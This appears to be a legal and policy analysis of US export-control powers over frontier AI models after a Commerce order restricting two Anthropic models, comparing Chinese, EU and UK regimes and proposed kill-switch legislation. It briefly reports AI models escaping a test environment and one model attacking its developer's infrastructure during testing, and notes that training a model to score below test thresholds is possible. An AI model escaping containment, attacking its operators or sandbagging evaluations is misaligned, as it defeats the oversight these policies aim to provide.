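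The framework required by the executive order could have cleared this up. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House had still not released it when CBS News (2026) checked on 10 September, or by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that outsiders could not settle: which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. According to press reports, it exempts open-weight models, which no one can withdraw after release.

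The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, because a list of what the NSA measures could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to score below the threshold. But publishing who selects partners, how long each stage lasts and how an organisation can challenge its exclusion would reveal nothing about a model's abilities.

### Is the arrangement voluntary?

The administration can make a reasonable case that its review of AI models is voluntary. The executive order does not require companies to submit models, and it explicitly states that it creates no licensing requirement. OpenAI could legally have refused the request it received, and it got clearance within two weeks despite openly criticising the process. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law, and by the end of June it was offering officials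 more access than the order asked for. On this view, the letter of 12 June was an emergency measure against one product, taken under a separate law, and Commerce dropped it once the company had improved its safeguards.

The case against relies most on what Kessler, who runs export controls, told the House. Asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, he answered that any company thinking of ignoring the order's process now knows that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread. His answer linked the voluntary framework to the power used against Anthropic. An unnamed official had told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Spencer Fane calls the framework coercive in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026)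 argues that it amounts to a licence because officials now set the standards, pick the early users and decide the release date. The paper accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it warns, without claiming that this has happened, that a president could use the same secrecy to favour allies or companies in which his family has invested.

Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with the administration's account. The order is voluntary in its legal form, and probably in practice for developers whose models fall well below the threshold. But a developer with a model as capable as Mythos knows that if it declines to take part, Commerce may send it a letter backed by criminal penalties, and its product may be offline the same evening. "Licensing" is not quite accurate either, because a company that applies for a licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against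 a refusal. The published framework might show that companies have more freedom than this. It would also be evidence of more freedom if a developer released a covered model without taking part and heard nothing from Commerce.

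## Whether US law allows it

No court has decided whether the Commerce Department had the power to send Anthropic Lutnick's letter of 12 June, so nobody knows whether it could lawfully send another. Legal analysis can help answer that question, but it cannot show whether the order, which took two models offline for 18 days, did any good. Even a lawful order could leave attackers free to use another company's model.

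BIS sends is-informed letters fairly often. They usually require American makers of chips and chip-making equipment to get a licence before dealing with particular customers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes this practice and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

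The letter bound Anthropic in its dealings with an ordinary foreign customer only if the export rules covered its models, using one over the internet counted as an export, and at least one of the powers Lutnick cited applied to foreigners everywhere.

### Is a model an "item"?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that the EAR apply to "items", which are commodities, software and technology. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. For example, the drawings for an engine part are technology because a factory needs them to make the part. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify anything that a company would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to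 develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before systems like Fable 5 existed.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls a model's weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them.

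Published technology and software fall outside the EAR. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exemption, since the public was already using Fable 5. The argument looks weak because the 2016 rule defines "published" as available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and Fable 5's users could send it prompts but could not copy the model or pass it on. The exemption fits open-weight models much better, so BIS has the least power over them, even though they are the hardest to recall.

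### Is using a model an export?

Section 734.13 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covers sending an item out of the United States. It also covers "deemed exports", which are releases to foreign persons inside the country, but only of technology or source code. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

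When someone in Berlin sends Fable 5 a prompt, the weights stay on the server and the user receives only an answer. BIS had long taken the view that providing such a service does not export the underlying software. It said so in three advisory opinions, which are replies to companies that ask how the rules apply to them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told one company that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider shipped no commodity, software or technology to the customer. It also said that the provider did not have to ask customers their nationality. In June 2026 Anthropic had to shut down two models because it could not determine its customers' nationality.

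In 2011 BIS decided that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licences for foreign engineers who maintain its servers and can see customers' controlled data there. López-Casero (2011), in *The export control implications of cloud computing*, found this hard to reconcile with the idea of a deemed export. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* notes that a foreign employee who gets access to controlled technology other than the customers' data could still need a licence.

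The closest match to Anthropic's case is the *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A company had asked about an online store whose customers used applications on its servers without downloading them. BIS answered that the store exported no software. The question covered encryption software already on the government's control list, but BIS still saw no basis for requiring a licence when foreign governments used it on an American server.

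The 2016 rule supports the same conclusion. Harvard Law Review quotes BIS's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Customers of Fable 5 do not see its weights or source code.

Commerce has some room to distinguish these precedents. Each opinion covers only the facts that the company presented, and the provider in the 2009 case could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model and screens the traffic. The 2014 opinion also helps the government because it states that "there may be export of technology" even where there is no export of software. But the opinions remain on BIS's website, and companies have relied on them for years. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, so it is hard to tell how Commerce would distinguish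 the opinions.

The letter was easiest to defend in court where it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, at least those who worked directly with the weights, because giving them access is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 but kept the licence requirement for most foreign customers, which was the hardest part of the order to defend.

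### The government's best replies

Commerce could argue that enough answers from a model amount to a copy of it. In distillation, a group sends a model a massive number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters Commerce's possible argument with a comparison to ordinary software. People write and read a program as source code, and a computer runs it as object code. A skilled person can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports.

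The comparison helps foreigners inside the United States more than those abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. Distillation does not explain why the June order should require a hospital in Leeds to get a licence to send a single query, because distillation takes a great many queries and a company can limit them.

Another reply treats the models' answers as the controlled technology. Rozenshtein notes that if software for carrying out cyberattacks is subject to the EAR, the information necessary to develop or use it could be too. An answer containing such information does cross the border, which removes the main difficulty with calling access an export. This theory also fits the sentence about technology in the 2014 opinion. But Lutnick put the licence requirement on the two models and did not mention particular answers. Most of what foreign customers asked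 for, such as help with ordinary programs, had nothing to do with attacks. The theory would support a licence requirement for certain answers, or an order to block them.

The remaining argument for a blanket ban is precaution. If a model's safeguards sometimes fail, no one can know in advance which user will get a dangerous answer, so the government might have to stop all foreign access until the developer fixes them. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would have to rest on this argument, and that the argument depends on whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, which is disputed. He called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

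The government's strongest case combines the last two arguments, that some answers are controlled technology and that only a ban on access can reliably prevent the model from giving them. A court would still have to accept that the whole service is an export because it might give a controlled answer. BIS's own statements about potential access make that hard to accept.

### Military intelligence in named countries

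Lutnick's main authority under the EAR was section 744.22. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in two more heavily restricted groups, such as Iran and North Korea. A letter under this section can require a licence for "specific exports" that might reach those countries' military intelligence.

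The definition of a military-intelligence *end use* is narrow, covering work such as developing, operating or repairing items on certain military lists in support of a military-intelligence organisation. Searching a foreign power company's software for flaws would not obviously qualify. The definition of an *end user* helps Commerce more, because it covers any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a listed country's armed forces. The rule names Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, as one such organisation. If the GRU might get hold of Mythos 5, Commerce does not have to show that the agency would use the model on a weapon.

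Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. But it objects to Lutnick's conclusion that every foreign person should need a licence, regardless of country or purpose, and calls that requirement "without precedent".

Commerce can argue that a rule limited to users in Russia would accomplish little, because a GRU officer could use a front company in Cyprus or a stolen account in Canada. The regulation covers the risk of diversion for this reason. But the word "specific" must also have some effect, and "any destination worldwide" is not specific. A court might accept a rule for countries or types of customer with a record of diversion, but it would be more skeptical of one that treated Canada's hospitals as a likely route to Russian intelligence.

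BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. If it had applied that policy to every application, a German bank would have faced the same presumption as an applicant buying for the GRU.

### What the power over emerging technology requires

Lutnick also relied on 50 US Code section 4817(b)(1), ECRA's provision on emerging and foundational technologies. FindLaw's copy of the text as it stood in January 2024 expressly allows interim controls, such as a notice that one person must get a licence. Congress therefore approved the kind of letter Lutnick sent, at least for technology the government has identified under the section's procedure.

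That procedure involves the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, among others. They must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would work. The procedure must also include a period of public notice and comment. On 18 June, in the letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what authority it had to skip it.

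Kessler testified in July that is-informed letters do not need approval from other departments. That answers the question for section 744.22, but not for section 4817, under which the government must identify a technology before controlling it. Commerce could cite its November 2018 request for public comment on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but requesting comments on a whole field is far from identifying a technology to control, let alone two products that Anthropic released more than seven years later.

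The statute sets two other limits. When officials choose how strict a control should be, they must consider which countries already face restrictions and the likely uses and users. That seems hard to reconcile with setting the same requirement for every country. Officials also may not use section 4817 to control technology covered by section 1702(b), which protects, among other things, the free exchange of "informational materials" such as books, films and news. Congress copied this limit on emergency economic powers into section 4817, although Harvard Law Review describes the EAR as lacking it, which may be right for the EAR in general.

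A court would still have to decide whether a model's answers count as informational materials. An explanation of how a flaw works seems closer to that category than a finished program for breaking into a computer. The exemption also excludes some material that export law controls on security grounds.

The government needs only one of the two powers Lutnick cited to be valid. Section 744.22 is probably the stronger basis, but for a narrower order than the one he issued. Under either power, there is still the more basic question of whether remote use is an export at all.

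### Other powers the government could have used

BIS could have put cyber-capable models on its control list, where every item has a classification number. Listing an item normally takes time, but BIS can use a temporary category, 0Y521, while it works out a permanent classification. Mayer Brown suggests publishing a control under 0Y521 once officials know which technical features concern them.

BIS used the category for AI software in January 2020, when it listed certain software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. It required a licence to export the software anywhere except Canada. The rule took effect immediately, and BIS accepted comments afterwards. The rule was public and applied to any company whose product matched the description. A similar listing for AI models would remove much of the secrecy of the June letter. It would not settle whether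 remote use is an export, because the encryption software in the 2014 opinion was also on the control list.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further towards controlling models by creating a classification for the weights of some advanced closed models. Its threshold was the amount of computing used in training, which is only a rough guide to hacking ability. The rule covered weights, so it too would not have restricted people using the models remotely. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying that it "stifled American innovation", and did not enforce it. Thirteen months later, the administration had no listed category for Anthropic's models.

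The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president broader powers after he declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. These cover transactions in property in which a foreign person has an interest, and the Treasury has already used them to stop Americans providing certain cloud services to Russia. They might therefore suit remote access better than the EAR do. But the informational-materials exemption applies, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review considers the standing emergency order on information technology poorly suited, because it was meant for risky imports and requires officials to identify particular adversaries. On the whole, it considers the Act an even weaker legal basis than the EAR.

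ECRA also lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate some activities of US persons, even where no item crosses a border. In its 2009 opinion, BIS noted that a cloud service outside the EAR's export rules could still need a licence if the provider knew it would directly assist certain foreign weapons programmes. When Congress passed ECRA, it included support for foreign military intelligence among the activities BIS can regulate, and BIS later issued rules to implement this. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the controls to a wider range of military and intelligence users.

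This power looks like the best existing fit for the danger Lutnick described. Selling model access to an arm of Chinese military intelligence provides a service to that organisation, whether or not it is an export. But the power fits well because it is narrow. It would support a ban on serving such organisations, and perhaps a duty to look for their front companies, but not cutting off a British customer's access when nobody suspects that customer of anything.

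The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to put orders for national defence first. An official might try to use the allocation power to reserve a model for operators of power grids and water systems. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the market. The Act was written for shortages, whereas the government's complaint in June was that too many people could use Fable 5.

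### Americans using a model at home

None of the export powers gives the government a clear way to stop a US citizen from using an American company's model in the United States. Lutnick's letter did not restrict such use. Read literally, though, it could have covered an American who logged in from Paris, because it applied to any destination as well as to any foreign person.

| Existing power | Foreign customer using the model remotely | US citizen using it at home |
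|---|---|---|
| Export controls on weights | No, unless the customer receives the weights | No |
| Export controls on the model itself | Disputed; BIS's earlier opinions suggest not | No |
| Controls on US persons' support for foreign military intelligence | Only with a link to such an organisation | No, unless the citizen provides such support |
| Emergency economic powers | Possibly, subject to the informational-materials exemption | No, without a foreign interest in the transaction |
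| Defense Production Act | Untested | Untested, and a poor fit |

The executive order of 2 June does not fill this gap. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order cites no statute authorizing a licensing scheme, and argues that courts would quickly stop a scheme without plausible legal support. On this reading, the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing gives up a power the president did not have. An official who wants to decide which Americans get early access to a model therefore needs the developer's cooperation.

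### Pressure without an order

The government has several ways to get developers to participate, including using its position as a customer. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) thinks this could turn the voluntary framework into a requirement without a licensing law. An agency buying an AI system could refuse bids from developers outside the framework, or give participants a better score. Tillipman expects the scoring preference to come first and later become stricter.

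FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, is a precedent. It began as guidance from the White House budget office, became a practical condition of selling cloud services to the government, and was eventually written into law by Congress. Contract terms can also put pressure on companies that don't sell to the government themselves. A contractor that builds someone else's model into its product has to certify that it meets the contract's terms, and may be liable if that is false, so it has reason to demand the same commitments from the model's developer.

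Some of these mechanisms already exist. A presidential memorandum issued within days of the June order requires defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. A losing bidder may be able to challenge the published terms of a contract, but Tillipman doubts it could always challenge the classified test behind them.

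Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that even a customer this powerful has to give reasons, and that courts may disagree about how good those reasons must be. When the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it also ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the government's record for these actions "slim". In a separate case, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Neither case concerns the June letter or the EAR.

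A request backed by a threat may also violate the Constitution. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It could not ban books, but distributors stopped selling the titles. The Supreme Court held this to be unconstitutional censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because it supported gun rights. The Court unanimously let the claim go ahead and repeated that officials may persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing speech.

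Judges tell persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences. The two White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 do not issue export licences, but Commerce had used its licensing power against OpenAI's main rival two weeks earlier. The government has not published the request, so outsiders can't judge its tone. A later plaintiff could cite Kessler's July remark about the "tools" available against uncooperative companies, which would be better evidence of coercion than OpenAI had in June.

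A larger obstacle for any such plaintiff is that these cases protect speech, and courts have not settled when providing access to an AI model counts as speech. The officials in *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* were also accused of objecting to a message, whereas the White House was worried about a capability. A developer may prefer to comply quietly, as the distributors and insurers did in those cases, but someone shut out of the model might still be able to sue. Publishers brought the case against the Rhode Island commission, and the NRA brought the one against New York's regulator.

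### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a litigation-technology start-up and Anthropic customer, sued over the June letter in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that the letter went beyond what ECRA and other statutes allow, and that its contract gave it a right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the informational-materials exemption protected Fable 5 and its answers.

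Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of the deal that ended the controls may not be impartial.

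The next challenger could face the same problem, because Commerce can withdraw a letter before a judge rules on it. Congress has also exempted most decisions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people usually use to challenge agency decisions as arbitrary. A plaintiff can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win than a complaint about poor reasoning. Weak legal authority may therefore restrain the department less than one would expect, because an order can achieve its purpose in three weeks even if a court might strike it down after six months.

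### What Congress has proposed

The bill closest to the June dispute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, would add remote access to the activities that ECRA covers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a location other than the item's, if Commerce determines that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate banking committee. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* showed no further action by June.

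Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that existing law does not cover remote access. The Senate sponsors seem to agree, at least in part. When they introduced their version in December 2025, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Sen. Dave McCormick, 2025) stated that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power they think an agency already has, and courts tend to be wary of reading much into bills that have not become law.

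If the bill passed, Commerce would no longer have to treat using a model as releasing it, which is the government's greatest difficulty in controlling foreign users' access. Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item under ECRA, and it would gain no power over Americans in the United States, because the definition covers only foreign persons. The bill requires Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations, but not to get their approval.

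Two bills introduced on 23 July would apply to developers regardless of their customers' nationality. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in committee. Its sponsors describe a system of disclosure and testing, which is different from a power to decide who may use a model. Such a system could give officials better evidence than they had in June.

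The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a sufficiently large model, and that defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day.

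Accounts of the bill differ on when the department could act. Tom's Hardware describes a power that applies once a deployed model *causes* catastrophic harm. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes one that applies to systems that *could* cause it. Officials could have argued that the broader version covered Fable 5, but the narrower one would not have, because no one had shown that the Amazon bypass led to any such harm. Under either version, a shutdown would affect Americans directly. In August Lieu called for Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. Like the other bills, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

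Shortly before Anthropic received its letter, its chief executive, Amodei, had called for the government to have a broader power. He wrote in a June essay that it should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model that presents unacceptable risks in light of a third-party assessment. Rozenshtein recounts that Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A law granting this power would not depend on exports or foreigners, so it could block a model's release to anyone in the United States. It would also give a developer the assessor's findings to contest.

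Giving officials the power to block a release would not settle who gets access to a model that only some people may use. In June officials decided this by letter for Mythos 5 and, it seems, in private talks for GPT-5.6. None of the three bills, as their sponsors describe them, sets out how an organisation could apply for access or appeal against being left out.

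## How other governments control access

China, the European Union and the United Kingdom also have rules or arrangements for advanced AI models, most of which are public. Like the American ones, they give a hospital or small security firm no way to apply for access to a specific restricted model. China decides which AI services its public can use, and in October 2026 it began registering transfers of some AI technology abroad. The EU can restrict a model across its market, while the UK tests models by agreement with developers and leaves release decisions to them.

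### China: registration of public services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. These requirements cover ordinary chatbots. The regulator counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024.

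The assessment is mostly about content, so a model could pass without anyone measuring how well it writes exploits. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and violations of privacy. Providers should have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable.

The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese security firm can therefore run a powerful model internally without registering it under these rules.

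China could control access for individual users more easily than the United States, because separate Chinese rules, in force since January 2023, require providers of text generators and chatbots to verify users' real identities. Neither set of rules makes access to stronger models depend on a user's identity, but the government would already have much of the system needed to do that.

Foreign models face further barriers in China. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the regulator can have other agencies block it or take other technical measures against it. Under the 2024 standard, a provider that builds on another company's model must use a registered one, so a Chinese app cannot forward its users' prompts to an unregistered American model. Anthropic also refuses to serve China, so a Chinese hospital would not get Mythos even if Beijing dropped these rules.

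### China: new flaws go to the state

Another set of Chinese rules controls what people do with the flaws they find, whether or not they used AI to find them. The *Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities of Network Products*, in force since September 2021, require companies that provide hardware or software in China to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, which is usually before a patch is ready. The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics and likely harm.

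Independent researchers do not have the same duty to report, but the provisions encourage them to tell the product's maker about flaws they find. They generally may not publish a flaw before the patch is out, and they may not give an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the maker.

These rules could affect the American programmes because several Glasswing partners sell products in China. If Mythos finds a flaw in one of those products, the partner may have to describe it to a Chinese ministry before finishing the repair. The text is less clear about how far this duty binds a foreign parent company, as opposed to its Chinese subsidiary.

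The EU has a narrower reporting duty. From 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to warn the authorities about a flaw in their products within 24 hours, but only if they know that attackers are already exploiting it. The Chinese ministry also learns about flaws that attackers may not have found yet, which would be much more valuable to an intelligence service.

*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced where the Chinese reports go. It found that the industry ministry shares them with the national computer emergency response centre, whose partners include a company that has worked for the military and an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. It also described a parallel channel in which 151 security companies supply flaws directly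 to the intelligence ministry. Based on the intelligence ministry's requirements, the study calculated that these companies must supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical.

The study is strong evidence that Chinese intelligence can see many flaws before the public does. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence officers use the flaws reported under the 2021 rules, because it does not trace any particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack. The best additional evidence is a 2022 report by Microsoft, which saw China-based groups use more zero-days in the first full year of the rules and thought the rules were a likely reason. The timing fits, but those groups could also have become better at finding flaws themselves, or defenders better at noticing attacks.

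### China: the export rules of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its first export controls that name AI hacking technology. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by the commerce and science ministries, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, listed under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and the ministries took comments until 15 November.

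China would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code under a draft revision of its export-control catalogue, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities would go on the restricted list, so exporters would need a licence. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and might reach hostile groups outside any government's control. This is close to the American argument of June.

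The ban's effect on a general-purpose model that can write exploits is less clear. Such a model might count as banned technology for malicious code, restricted technology for finding flaws, or neither. Separately, the draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Anyone can check a parameter count, but it is a poor measure of hacking ability because a smaller model with better training may be more dangerous.

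The spokesperson's answer on remote access is nearly the reverse of the American order. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection between programs) would not. A foreign customer could therefore keep prompting a restricted Chinese model without a licence, whereas Lutnick's letter required a licence for that kind of use. The spokesperson did not say whether the same applies to technology on the banned list.

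China's proposed export controls are also lenient towards open-weight models. They would not apply to technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. They would not cover GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai that did nearly as well as Mythos Preview in two of Anthropic's exploit tests, because Z.ai published its weights in August. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the proposal does not name the model. Future open releases could get automatic licences, which the spokesperson described as close to immediate approval on filing.

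These exceptions make the draft look better suited to tracking Chinese technology than to keeping hacking tools away from attackers, since an attacker abroad could use a hosted model or download an open one. The ministry describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) puts it in the context of competition with Washington. The exception for hosted models has some security justification, because the provider can watch for abuse and close an account, but this does not apply to open weights.

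The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue is in force, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology to a foreign party, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can also require registration in other cases by sending a notice. This somewhat resembles the American is-informed letter, though the announcement requires registration and does not mention a licence at this stage. Companies must state the recipient, the destination, the value of the deal and the intended use on the form. This will give officials the information about recipients that they would need if they later wanted to refuse some of them.

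Companies began to register within a week. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a 22 October statement by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. People outside China had been using DeepSeek's models for years, so registration mainly gave the government a record and a point at which it could intervene.

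MiniMax has also started to restrict access itself. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, published in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) reports that the company withheld some abilities from the public version of its M4 model and would offer them to a limited number of "compliant domestic research institutions". MiniMax said that during testing, M4 had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and attacked the company's own infrastructure. The arrangement closely resembles Glasswing, but with only Chinese members. Neither the registration rules nor the October announcement requires developers to do this, and it is unclear whether officials were involved in choosing the institutions.

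### The European Union: power over a whole market

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models to the group. Developers of systemic-risk models must test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 lists offensive hacking as one of four risks that these developers should always assess.

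Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It works in steps:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through an API or by other technical means, including to source code.
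3. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk.
4. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls the last two steps requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

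This power applies to a product and its supplier. The Commission can stop Anthropic from offering a model in the EU, but the Act gives it no procedure for allowing a Dutch power company to use the model while refusing a Polish software firm. The Commission could influence who gets access by asking for safeguards. The code of practice suggests limiting API access to vetted users, for example, though the developer would normally do the vetting.

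The Commission also cannot make a developer serve anyone. When Anthropic turned off its models in June, European users lost a service that the Act gave them no right to. A market regulator can keep a model out of Europe, but it can do little for a European defender left out of an American programme. A recall would achieve little against an open-weight model.

A developer has better protection under the EU rules than under the June letter. Before acting, the Commission must normally give its reasons and allow the developer at least ten working days to reply, though it can shorten this period in an emergency. The developer can then challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts. The published criteria still leave room for judgement about when a concern becomes serious and substantiated.

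In the EU, national governments issue export licences, as Italy has for spyware, and the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods lets a member state control unlisted items for public security reasons. Under the regulation, exports include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. A government that wanted to restrict foreign use of a European model would therefore have a somewhat stronger argument from the law's text than Lutnick had, but it would still have to explain why receiving a model's answers amounts to receiving the model.

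### The United Kingdom: testing without a veto

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no regulatory powers. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government's founding paper, states that the institute is not a regulator. Developers give it access to their models by agreement, often before release. It measures what a model can do, reports the results to the developer and publishes some of them. The developer can still release a model that the institute thinks is too dangerous.

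At a summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that several of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute such access. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before their launch.

Because the institute cannot block a launch, companies have less reason to hide weaknesses from it, and it can publish an unwelcome result without having to defend a legal order. But it depends on companies continuing to cooperate, and a developer with a particularly worrying model may be the least willing. The institute also cannot get British organisations onto a partner list.

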